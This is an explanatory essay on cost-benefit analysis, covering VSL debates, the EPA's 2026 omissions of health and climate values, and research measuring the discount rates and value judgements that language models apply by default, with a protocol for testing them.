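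Defenders of the VSL reply that people have to make decisions before they know how things will turn out. A parent who drives a child to a birthday party accepts a tiny risk of a fatal crash, and the decision to drive is not a mistake even if a crash happens. By Broome's test, a government could never build a road, because somebody will eventually die on it. This is a good reply when the people at risk also get the benefits, as they do with roads, but it is weaker when the benefits go to others and nobody pays the compensation.

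Viscusi and Sunstein both add that a decision implies a value for a prevented death even when no one states a figure. After fuel savings, the electric buses cost the city about $15 million more than diesel in present value, and they prevent 2.25 deaths over fifteen years. If the city buys them for their health benefits, it values a prevented death at $8.0 million or more, and if it rejects them because of the cost, it values one at less. Without a stated figure, these implicit values can differ widely between departments, so that one spends $50 million to prevent a death while another turns down a project that would do so for $1 million. Moving money from the first department to the second would prevent more deaths. Leaving deaths out of the analysis altogether gives them an implicit value of zero. The EPA began doing this in January 2026 for certain health effects of ozone and fine particles,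 according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). A language model that has to weigh lives without a stated figure will also apply an implicit value of its own.

The argument about implicit values shows that decisions have consequences at the margin, but not that willingness to pay is the right source for the value. A city could instead ask a citizens' assembly how much to spend, or set a maximum risk for any resident and find the cheapest way to stay within it. Ackerman and Heinzerling can also accept that every budget implies some figure while denying that the figure should determine the decision.

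Critics also suspect that cost-benefit analysis mostly serves to block regulation. *Saving lives through administrative law and economics* (Graham, 2008) disputes this, drawing on Graham's experience as an official to argue that during the Bush administration such analysis helped to advance lifesaving rules as well as to stop other rules. A high VSL makes stricter rules easier to justify, and an official who wants one may find a figure of $14 million per prevented death more useful in a budget meeting than the claim that life is priceless.

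An analyst can help both sides without settling this dispute. They can report the number of deaths prevented, the ages and incomes of the people at risk, and the cost net of other benefits before applying a VSL. A council member who objects to putting a price on a life can still use those figures to decide whether preventing two or three early deaths is worth $15 million of the city's money.

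## Deciding which effects get a money value at all

If the analyst leaves soot out of the bus analysis, the electric fleet costs $40 million more than diesel and saves $2 million a year. The savings total $30 million over fifteen years before discounting, so the electric fleet costs more than it saves at every discount rate, including zero. Describing the cleaner air in the text would not change this result, because the total includes only effects with a money value.

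An effect without a money value counts as zero in the total. Omitting it can matter more than the choice of discount rate or VSL, as two EPA decisions from 2026 show.

### Fine particles and ozone

In January 2026 the EPA set new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, some of which power data centres. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles, both of which shorten lives. The agency had proposed stricter limits in 2024 and valued their health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. For the final rule, it estimated the costs to industry in dollars but not the health benefits. It also announced that it would stop putting a money value on reductions in ozone and fine particles until it had enough confidence in its modelling.

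Milford, in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, describes the EPA's old method. The agency modelled how much a rule would reduce people's exposure, estimated how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and multiplied those numbers by money values, including a VSL of $12 million in recent rules. For rules with smaller effects, such as the turbine limits, it used a shortcut, multiplying the tons of pollution avoided by an average health benefit per ton. For the final turbine rule, the EPA reported the tons and listed health effects, but did not estimate how many people would die or fall ill.

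The EPA has clarified that it still considers the health benefits of reducing air pollution and has only stopped giving them a dollar amount, as the trade association NEFI reported. Some accounts of the decision overstated the change, including Feldscher (2026), *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, which said the agency would consider only the costs to industry. Officials can weigh an effect that has no price, but Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, expect health to become less prominent in policy decisions. This seems likely when costs are given in dollars and benefits are only described in words.

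The EPA's reason was uncertainty. It said its earlier figures had given the public a "false sense of precision", and it objected in particular to single best estimates. The objection has some merit. Nobody knows how many turbines companies will build or where, and the shortcut relies on where turbines stood in the past. The evidence of harm is less certain in air that is already very clean, and the EPA's VSL is an average of old estimates that vary widely. When the agency tightened its particle standard in 2024, it said in a press release that each dollar spent could bring as much as $77 in health benefits, which is only the top of the range.

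These are good reasons to publish a range. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from Resources for the Future, says the EPA already did so, with decades of confidence intervals and sensitivity tests. For the 2024 turbine proposal, the agency took its estimates of the death risk from two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million older people on Medicare. The estimates differed, so the agency reported a low and a high result. Circular A-4 calls for ranges of this kind. If readers were ignoring the ranges, the agency could have made them more prominent.

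Uncertainty about an effect does not justify valuing it at zero, which is a very precise estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks a rule is equally likely to prevent no deaths, 10 deaths or 50 deaths. The average is 20 deaths prevented, worth $240 million at a VSL of $12 million. To arrive at zero, the analyst would have to be sure that the rule prevents no deaths, or expect it to cause as many as it prevents. Someone might be able to defend one of those claims about a particular pollutant.

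A wide range of estimates can also be enough to decide whether benefits exceed costs. Milford cites a 2017 federal review that put the benefits of 26 EPA air rules at $181 billion to $665 billion and their costs at $42 billion to $50 billion. The highest benefit estimate is almost four times the lowest, but even the lowest is more than three times the highest cost estimate.

The EPA did not apply its standard to both costs and benefits. Resources for the Future found six lines on uncertainty about costs in the turbine analysis, ending with a remark that the costs may be overestimates. Nobody knows how many turbines companies will build, and this uncertainty affects the costs as much as the benefits. Doubts about the VSL are no reason to stop estimating deaths, since analysts apply the VSL only at the last step. Milford recommends that the agency report the deaths and illnesses a rule prevents,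 and when it prevents them, next to the dollar figures.

The agency also complained that reductions in particles and ozone accounted for most of the benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants. That may be a fair legal objection if Congress wrote the law for another purpose. In a cost-benefit analysis, though, a prevented death counts the same whether or not the rule was meant to prevent it.

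Not all the critics favour stricter rules. Fraas and colleagues, writing in a Cato Institute magazine, also criticise the Biden administration for changing the guidelines to suit its own goals. Milford notes that regulated companies lose something too, because an analysis without benefits can't show that a rule's costs exceed its benefits. The EPA now plans to re-examine its methods and seek peer review before it estimates these effects again, "even for informational purposes". The review might well improve the estimates, but until then the EPA is implicitly valuing these effects at zero, which no reviewer has recommended.

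### The repeal of the vehicle standards

In February 2026 the EPA repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks. It also withdrew the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which had obliged it to set such standards. The agency mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicles to address climate change, but it also made an economic case. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) projects more than $1.3 trillion in savings from 2027 to 2055, with $1.1 trillion from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from avoided purchases of chargers.

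That figure leaves out every cost of the repeal. The full analysis, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), has four scenarios, with costs of $420 billion to $1.47 trillion at a 3% discount rate. Most of the costs are for fuel, repairs and maintenance, because vehicles will burn more petrol and diesel without the standards. In the net results below, a plus sign means the repeal makes the country better off.

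| Scenario | Net result at 3% | Net result at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fuel prices, all fuel costs | −$180 billion | +$89 billion |
| Low oil price, all fuel costs | +$250 billion | +$320 billion |
| Expected fuel prices, first 2.5 years of fuel costs | +$790 billion | +$600 billion |
| Low oil price, first 2.5 years of fuel costs | +$920 billion | +$680 billion |

In the first scenario, the advice reverses at a discount rate of around 5%, because buyers save on the vehicle immediately and pay for the extra fuel later. At 3%, the average vehicle becomes $2,330 cheaper, but the country ends up about $380 worse off per vehicle sold.

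Elsewhere, the discount rate matters less than what the agency counts. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% changes a result by at most about $270 billion, while counting only the first 2.5 years of fuel changes it by $670 billion to $970 billion at the 3% rate.

The Daily Herald reports that several former EPA officials told Bloomberg the first scenario is closest to how the agency used to do such analyses. The agency's side warned against "cherry-picking one projected scenario out of many". That warning is fair, but it applies at least as well to the $1.3 trillion figure, which is not the net result of any scenario.

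Two years earlier, the EPA had estimated that adopting its latest standards would bring net benefits of about $2 trillion for cars and lighter trucks and $280 billion for heavy vehicles. It has therefore found net benefits both in adopting standards and, in three scenarios out of four, in repealing them. Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) warns that the different methods make the results hard to compare. The agency still forecasts emissions but no longer gives them a money value. The forecasts themselves are nearly the same. The agency expected the 2024 rules to avoid 8,225 million tons of greenhouse gases by 2055, and it expects the repeal to add 8,300 million.

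Outside economists who restored some of the missing effects got very different results. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack estimate a loss of at least $700 billion through 2050 from the repeal for light-duty vehicles alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports a loss of $670 billion after correcting the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors. The two figures are close, but they may not cover the same vehicles, years and effects, so one does not necessarily confirm the other.

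### Where the difference comes from

Three choices explain most of the gap between the EPA and Resources for the Future. Evidence could settle only part of each choice.

| The EPA's choice | Fact or forecast | Value judgement | In the $700 billion loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No climate damages | How much damage the extra emissions will do | How much weight to give later generations and people abroad | Yes |
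| No air-quality effects | How many more people will die or fall ill | What a lower risk of death is worth | No |
| Only 2.5 years of fuel savings | Why buyers pay so little for efficiency | Whether savings that buyers overlooked should count | Yes, through a model of how consumers fare |

Resources for the Future accepts some of the EPA's other changes as ordinary updates. Congress had ended the subsidies for electric cars, and forecasts of fuel prices, made before the Iran war, had fallen. The low-price scenarios assume oil at $47 a barrel instead of $91, and it is too early to know whether that was reasonable.

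The fuel cutoff is the hardest of the three choices to judge. Car buyers often seem to pay less extra for an efficient car than its fuel savings are worth. In the studies that the EPA reviewed, the preferred estimates of the share of fuel savings that buyers pay for range from 16% to 101%. Perhaps buyers don't pay attention to the savings or never calculate them, in which case the standards gave them real savings that the repeal takes away. Or perhaps efficient cars lack something buyers want, such as power or range, and this hidden loss cancels the savings.

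An analysis that counts all the fuel savings but ignores the lost power implicitly values that power at zero, which favours regulation. The EPA is right to worry about this, but its 2.5-year scenarios go to the other extreme by assuming that hidden losses cancel all the later savings. The agency thinks both explanations are probably partly true and uses the scenarios to bound the answer. It says that counting all the fuel probably overstates the cost of the repeal and that counting only 2.5 years probably understates it. The gains of $790 billion and $920 billion are therefore the ends of two ranges most favourable to repeal, even before counting climate effects.

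The two scenarios with expected fuel prices differ by $970 billion at the 3% rate. The repeal would break even if hidden losses offset only about 19% of that difference. If only fuel and vehicles mattered, the EPA would have a respectable case for the repeal.

The research does not settle how large the hidden losses are. A 2023 study in the EPA's review found that better fuel economy leaves buyers slightly worse off once they give up performance for it. But according to Niskanen Center's *EPA’s deregulatory claim doesn’t survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, a 2025 study in the same review found that higher standards had raised public wellbeing by $83 billion, even after allowing for higher prices and lost performance. The EPA's decision to apply the 2.5-year cutoff to heavy trucks as well is hard to defend, because the agency assumes in its own model that truck operators look up to ten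 years ahead.

Even with perfect evidence, deciding whether to count savings that buyers ignored would require a value judgement. Someone who thinks a government should respect people's choices may not want to count them, while someone who cares about how people fare will, because drivers save the money whether or not they considered it when buying.

On climate damage, the EPA argued that the uncertainty is much larger than the small amount of warming the repeal would cause. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2025) supports the repeal on the similar ground that even the largest feasible cuts in US vehicle emissions would be too small to detect in global climate data. That may be true, but an undetectable effect can still be large in total. A shopkeeper who short-changes a million customers by one cent each takes $10,000 without any of them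 noticing. At the EPA's 2023 value of $190 a ton, the extra 8.3 billion tons would cause about $1.6 trillion in damage.

The $190 figure depends heavily on the discount rate, and counting only damage within the United States would make it much lower. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigned against the repeal, puts the climate harm at up to $4.2 trillion in *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans’ Health and Well-Being*. Estimates this far apart are a reason to distrust any single one, including zero. OMB's 2025 instruction to stop pricing such damage in most cases may have left the EPA little choice, but it doesn't justify the zero.

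The EPA handled uncertainty about fuel prices differently. It describes prices ten or fifteen years ahead as difficult to predict, so it ran the analysis at two sets of prices. It could also have run the analysis at two values for climate damage and two for health.

The $700 billion loss leaves out air quality. A November 2026 Resources for the Future article on health impacts estimated that harm separately at about $780 billion and projected 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. Those figures cover more than the vehicle repeal, including the rollback of power plant standards, so the $780 billion can't be added to the $700 billion.

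### A check for any analysis

A reader can test any analysis for implicit zeros by listing every effect that it describes only in words and every likely effect that it does not mention. For each effect, the reader records the direction and, if possible, the size in tons, deaths or hours, and then works out the breakeven value.

Knowing the direction of an unpriced effect is sometimes enough to tell whether a policy loses money. In the EPA's first scenario at 3%, the repeal already loses money, and pricing the damage to health and the climate would only increase the loss. In the other three, dividing the gain by 8.3 billion tons gives the climate damage per ton at which the repeal would break even.

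| Scenario at 3% | Gain from the repeal | Breakeven damage per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Low oil price, all fuel costs | $250 billion | $30 |
| Expected fuel prices, first 2.5 years of fuel costs | $790 billion | $95 |
| Low oil price, first 2.5 years of fuel costs | $920 billion | $111 |

This is rough because it treats a ton in 2050 like a ton today. Discounting makes later tons count for less, but they also do more damage. At $190 a ton, the repeal fails in every scenario. At $51, the US government's figure in 2021, it fails if all the fuel counts and passes if only the first 2.5 years do. Someone who accepts the lower figure therefore has to decide how to treat the fuel and the deaths from dirtier air before knowing whether the repeal is worthwhile.

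If the breakeven value is far outside anything a sensible person would defend, the analyst can describe the effect in words without pricing it and explain why. If it is within the plausible range, the analyst should price the effect with a range or admit that the total does not settle the question. If the effect's physical size is also unknown, the reader can ask how large it would have to be to change the result.

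An AI system can list a policy's effects quickly, but it may miss any that its sources omit. A system that drafts an analysis from the EPA's latest documents will find no dollar value for fine particles and may leave them out without comment. It helps to ask for a list of the policy's likely effects in a separate session, where the system hasn't seen the draft, and then compare that list with the draft.

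Suppose the draft for the city's buses mentions that electric buses are quieter but puts no money value on this. At a discount rate of 2.4%, electric buses already come out ahead, so counting the quiet would not change the result. At 5%, they fall short by $3.7 million, and the quiet would have to be worth about $350,000 a year to make up the difference. If 20,000 people live along the routes, that is about $18 a year each, and the council can ask them whether they would pay it.

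## Finding out which values a language model supplies by default

It takes experiments to learn which values a language model would use in the bus analysis, whereas a council can ask residents what a quieter street is worth to them.

Researchers have measured how models trade off money now against money later, lives in one country against lives in another, and money against waiting, pain or pollution. Hardly any of this work involves policy analysis, so it is better evidence of how easily a model's values shift than of the numbers a model would use in a report. Anyone commissioning a report who wants to know those numbers has to test for them, which is fairly easy.

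### Inferring a value from repeated choices

Most experiments don't ask a model what something is worth. They offer it a trade, record whether it accepts, and repeat the offer with different amounts. Suppose a model advises a household on whether to vote for a yearly tax that would pay for cleaner rivers. It nearly always recommends voting yes at $20 and no at $3,000. The researcher fits a curve to the votes:

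P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − βt)))

where t is the tax, α sets how likely a yes is when the policy is free, and β sets how fast support falls as the tax rises. At t = α/β, yes and no are equally likely, and researchers treat that tax as the model's willingness to pay. If α is 3 and β is 0.002, it is $1,500 a year.

A researcher can infer a model's discount rate in a similar way. If the model picks $100 now over any amount below $105 in a year, but picks the later payment when it is above $105, its implied rate is about 5%. When options differ in several ways, as hotel rooms do, the researcher estimates how much each feature changes the chance that the model picks a room, then divides that by the effect of a one-dollar price cut to get the feature's value in dollars.

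The ratio α/β can be calculated even when a model's choices make no sense. If a model votes yes at every price, β is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) left several small models out of their hotel study, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, because of problems such as always picking the first room listed or appearing to prefer higher prices.

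### Money now or later

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later sum ranged from $101 to $120. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of them, and found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. Across all four delays, the rate ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate can depend heavily on the delay, as it did for six of the models.

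| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

The researchers gave six of the models a user's name, trying 36 names in turn. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in rates and the name explained almost none, so the differences between models are not just noise. Adding a name is a small change to a prompt, though, and other studies found that bigger changes matter more.

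The questions were about ordinary dollars, which lose value through inflation, but the bus analysis uses inflation-adjusted dollars. The models' overall rates therefore need adjusting for inflation before they can be compared with 3.6%, the breakeven rate for the city's buses. Without that adjustment, all 16 rates are above 3.6% and would favour diesel. If inflation is 2%, the adjusted rates of about half the models favour electric.

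The reasons a model gives can also have little to do with public policy. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, partly because $5 would not make up for the nuisance of keeping track of a future payment. That is a sensible consideration for a personal assistant, but it has no bearing on how much weight a city should give to costs and benefits in 2040.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists give to people, with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers yield a discount rate k, where a sum A that arrives in D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today. The human controls had a k of about 0.013. The models' values were below 0.005, three to eight times lower.

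The models were therefore much more patient than people on this questionnaire, but they still discounted the future steeply. With a k of 0.0016, $100 in six months is worth about $78 today, compared with about $30 for the human controls and $98 at a 5% interest rate. Even a model with the lowest k would look extremely impatient in EconEvals.

Studies also disagree about how language models compare with people in discounting the future. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 discounted the future more steeply than human participants did.

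Results also differ on whether the rate falls as the delay grows. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months, and GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a rate that falls with delay. In EconEvals, the rate fell for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview but barely changed for GPT-5. Fish and colleagues suggest that a fixed cost of waiting could explain the high one-month rates. The declining official rates for long-term effects are justified by uncertainty about future growth, so a model's impatience over one month doesn't support them.

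Prompts can change these preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that future-oriented prompts led DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models that reason before answering, to choose later rewards. A request that mentions future generations might therefore get a lower discount rate than one that mentions this year's budget. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made one small model more impatient and a larger one more patient.

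### Lives in different countries

The best-known result from Mazeika and colleagues is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this ratio from many choices between two outcomes, in which the model could answer only "A" or "B".

They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and chose the values that best predicted the model's answers:

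P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. They then fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a × ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a).

The ratio therefore depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. When a is small, even a mild preference can produce a large ratio. As an invented example, suppose the square root in the first formula equals 1. If a is 1, a ratio of ten to one needs a utility gap of 2.3, and the model would choose the favoured country 99% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. If a is 0.2, the same ratio needs a gap of only 0.46, and the model would choose the favoured country 68% of the time.

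The result is not unique to GPT-4o. A blogger who ran a similar test on newer models found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people of different races and sexes roughly equally. Critics mostly object to the form of the question.

One objection to the forced-choice results is that the models could not answer that two outcomes were equally good. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked for stated preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In another test with a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued human lives equally. The forced choices may therefore have measured mostly how the models break ties. A tie-breaking tendency would still matter if an AI system had to break such a tie, but it is weaker than a belief that some lives are worth a tenth of others.

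The wording may also have misled the models. The question asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so it could treat each option as news about the world, including the quality of a country's hospitals. A critic who reworded the question found much weaker preferences between nationalities in GPT-4o.

The models also had to answer without reasoning first. In a comment quoted in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion, Mazeika said that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The person quoting the comment concluded that the whole effect disappears, a stronger claim than Mazeika made.

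*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which it is deployed. If so, a ranking from a bare quiz question may not hold when the same model is drafting a report for a health ministry.

These rankings also may not affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when an outcome they rank highly is at stake. More than half of its 8,400 blind quality comparisons were ties, and the rest showed no detectable advantage for the high-ranked outcomes.

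Together, the objections make the ten-to-one ratio a poor guide to the VSL GPT-4o would use for Japan or the United States. A model asked for a VSL would more likely look up an official figure. But the ratio is a good reason not to use a model's one-letter answers to compare the value of lives.

### Waiting, pain and pollution

Cedro and colleagues asked six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or refuse money for an inconvenience, such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. The price at which a model accepted half the time varied a lot between models. It also varied with details of the request, as the table shows for five of them.

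| Model | Standard wording | Reasoning before answering | User asks in the first person | Appointment with a doctor | Appointment with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 | €1.19 | €0.24 | €0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €0.96 | €0.96 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 | €2.49 | €5.82 | €8.90 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 | €2.93 | €31.98 | €2.10 |
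| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €10.50 | €6.74 | €7.95 | €12.60 |

Some of these changes are defensible, since waiting to see a doctor may be more worrying than waiting for a haircut. It's hard to defend GPT-4o halving the price because the prompt said "I" instead of "the user". Llama's price rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000 when the researchers asked in Chinese, though it looks stable in the table.

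The models' answers varied even more for pain. For an electric shock at half the user's tolerance, Llama accepted about €1 and GPT-4o almost €150, while Mixtral refused every offer up to €1,000. Some models turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, apparently because they treated free money as suspicious.

Transport analyses often depend on the value of time, which a model may adjust for income without being asked. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much a user should receive for a one-hour delay, changing only the user's country. The models' average answer was $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, gave $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa, and average income explained 84% of the variation in its answers between countries. Giving lower figures for poorer countries is in effect the same value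 judgement as using a lower VSL there.

Wording mattered here as well. Under one of three versions of the question, Mistral Large 3 gave $25, the highest amount on offer, for all 193 countries, so its real threshold may have been higher. More encouragingly, a 2026 study by Yan and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that models' valuations of travel time closely matched people's.

In the hotel study, larger models generally valued room features more highly than human guests did. The values rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when it described a student on a tight budget. This adjustment is useful to a hotel guest, but in a policy analysis it could lead a model to fit its values to whoever seems to be asking.

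In the experiment closest to a real policy parameter, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (*Greener Than Humans?*, 2026) asked 31 models for the economic cost of emitting one ton of carbon dioxide, and what it "should" cost. Most answers were between €50 and €200. The German Environment Agency's figure for 2024 is €300, based on a pure rate of time preference of 1%.

Eleven models gave figures of up to €100, roughly in line with the price of EU emission permits, which averaged €73.43 in 2025. A permit price depends on how many permits governments issue and how much companies want them, so it does not measure damage. The models may have given a permit price in place of a damage estimate, though the experiment can't show this. Most models also gave a figure for the economic cost that was equal to or higher than their figure for what the emission "should" cost, so an analyst who asks for a "carbon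 price" may get a lower number than one who asks for the damage.

A model's general attitudes do not reliably predict these figures. In the same study, 19 of the 31 models were more environmentally minded than the average German on both of the survey's attitude scales, yet most of the models valued a ton of carbon dioxide well below the official German figure.

### Tests that need no right answer

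Economists who ask people what a clean river is worth have no market price to check the answers against, so they have spent decades developing other ways to judge them. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these methods to language models.

The most useful tests check whether an answer changes when it should and only then. People should be less willing to buy something as its price rises, and should be willing to pay at least as much for a larger amount of a good as for a smaller one. Other tests check whether different ways of asking lead to the same value, and whether repeating a question gives the same answer. Economists can also compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, but they can't do this with a model because it doesn't buy anything.

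Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality in three US river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. The size and location of the improvement varied, and the household's income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. Ten repeats of each question produced 16,200 votes in total. The researchers asked the models for advice because this makes failures easier to judge. It is a mistake to advise a household to pay less for a larger improvement, whereas a person who offers less when answering for themselves may just be tired.

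Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the most basic test. In the first round, it advised a household with an income of $75,000 a year to vote yes every time, even at a cost of $3,000. GPT-4o mini still recommended a yes vote 87% of the time at that price. Support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest models in the study.

All the models did well when one policy offered everything another did and more, apart from one violation by Haiku that was small enough to be chance. They did worse when the policies covered areas of different sizes. Improving the whole region should be worth at least as much as improving the local watershed inside it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models passed every comparison that the researchers could score.

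Those two models' values were coherent but high. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times what people in the original survey would pay, and Terra's about six times. Both models' values also rose faster with income than people's usually do. The consistency tests could not have revealed either problem, and a model could pass them all with a crude rule such as "2% of income, less if the river is far away".

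The older models gave very different values depending on how they were asked. When asked directly for the highest acceptable tax, Haiku typically answered between $575 and $1,650 a year. Yet it had voted yes at $3,000 every time, even though the household in that question was poorer. Letting it reason before giving a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

Models that reason before answering also do better on other consistency tests. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models more often follow basic rules of rational choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the later payment about half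 the time, while several leading models chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time.

To adapt these tests to the contested values, an analyst can ask a model in separate sessions for the present value of $1 million in 15 years and in 30 years, then check that both answers imply the same discount rate or that the model explains the difference. The analyst can also ask how much it is worth to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and, separately, a 2-in-100,000 risk. The second answer should be almost exactly double the first. A model that fails either test shouldn't choose the values for an analysis, but passing both is no evidence that 2% is a better discount rate than 7%.

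### From choices to policy analyses

A model's choice between two sums of money does not reveal a social discount rate. In EconEvals, the model was choosing for one user, who could put the money in a savings account. A model that requires a 5% return for waiting because the bank pays 5% is giving good advice, but its choice does not show how much weight it would give to people living in 2126.

Inferring a model's default elasticity of marginal utility (η) from its choices between gambles can give badly wrong results. In the risk experiments in *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B valued gains almost in proportion to their size. Read literally, this implies an η of about zero, which means that an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor. Hardly anyone would use that value in the Ramsey rule, and a model's treatment of small gambles gives no reason to think the model would.

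In another EconEvals test, on fairness, models assigned tasks to four workers and had to balance company revenue against equal pay. Full equality would have cost about 30% of revenue. Fifteen of the 16 models leaned towards equality, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview leaned towards revenue. Those fifteen might still not use equity weights in an analysis for a US agency, whose official guidance has none.

If models mostly copy official or past values when they draft a policy analysis, their defaults may be more conventional than these experiments suggest. None of the experiments measured this, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a direct test of the discount rates and VSLs that models write into policy analyses. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the interest rates they measured carry over to other contexts.

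### A test that a commissioner can run

A commissioner can find out a model's defaults by requesting the same analysis many times.

1. Write a request that gives the facts and asks for a cost-benefit analysis with a recommendation. For the buses, the facts are the extra purchase cost, the yearly savings and the number of deaths prevented. The request should not mention a discount rate, a VSL or any official guidance.
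2. Run it 20 times, each in a new session with memory turned off. Use the settings planned for the real analysis, including web search if the model will have it.
3. Change one thing at a time and run each version 20 times. Try two rewordings, two other countries and two users with opposite politics, such as someone at a business group that wants fewer regulations and someone at an environmental charity.
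4. Repeat the whole set with other models. Three models and seven versions of the request make 420 runs.
5. For each run, record the discount rate, whether it allows for inflation, the VSL and its base year, the sources cited and the advice. Leave a blank if the model put no money value on the deaths.
6. Recalculate the net present value from the recorded values, in case the analysis states one rate and uses another.

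Twenty runs are enough to find the common defaults but can miss rare ones. If a model uses a 7% discount rate in one analysis out of ten, there is a 12% chance that the rate won't appear in 20 runs and a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten. The runs will probably differ in other ways, as AI agents' analyses of the same data often do, but only the values matter for this test.

Part of the resulting table might look like this. (The runs are invented, but the net present values follow from the city's figures.)

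| Model | Version of the request | Discount rate | VSL | Net present value | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 3% | $14.2 million | +$9.3 million | Electric |
| A | Original | 7% | $14.2 million | −$2.4 million | Diesel |
| A | City in the EU | 3% | $8.4 million | −$1.1 million | Diesel |
| B | Original | 3% | None | −$16.1 million | Diesel |
| B | User at a business group | 7% | $10.7 million | −$7.2 million | Diesel |
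| B | User at an environmental charity | 2% | $14.2 million | +$13.1 million | Electric |

A model should use a different VSL for a different country if the official figures differ, but its values should not change because the prompt is reworded or the user has different politics. The effect of politics is worth testing because Kunkel and colleagues found that models' environmental attitudes shifted towards the position the user had stated.

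Differences between versions of a prompt can be interpreted only by comparing them with the differences between identical runs. If 18 of 20 runs of the original prompt use 3%, but only 8 of 20 do so when the user works for a business group, the difference is probably not due to chance. If the rate varies that much between identical runs, the model has no stable default, and the rate in any single draft is partly due to chance.

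A model that uses the same discount rate in every run has a consistent default, but that rate may not be defensible. Agreement between models is weaker evidence for the rate than it seems, because the models may not have arrived at it independently. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect that this is because developers train them on overlapping data.

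The results apply only to the models tested, and a developer can change a model without changing its name. Alexander and Kling could access the two newest models in their study only under undated names, so anyone who repeats the survey may end up testing different models. It is best to run the test shortly before the real analysis and to save the date and the full outputs.

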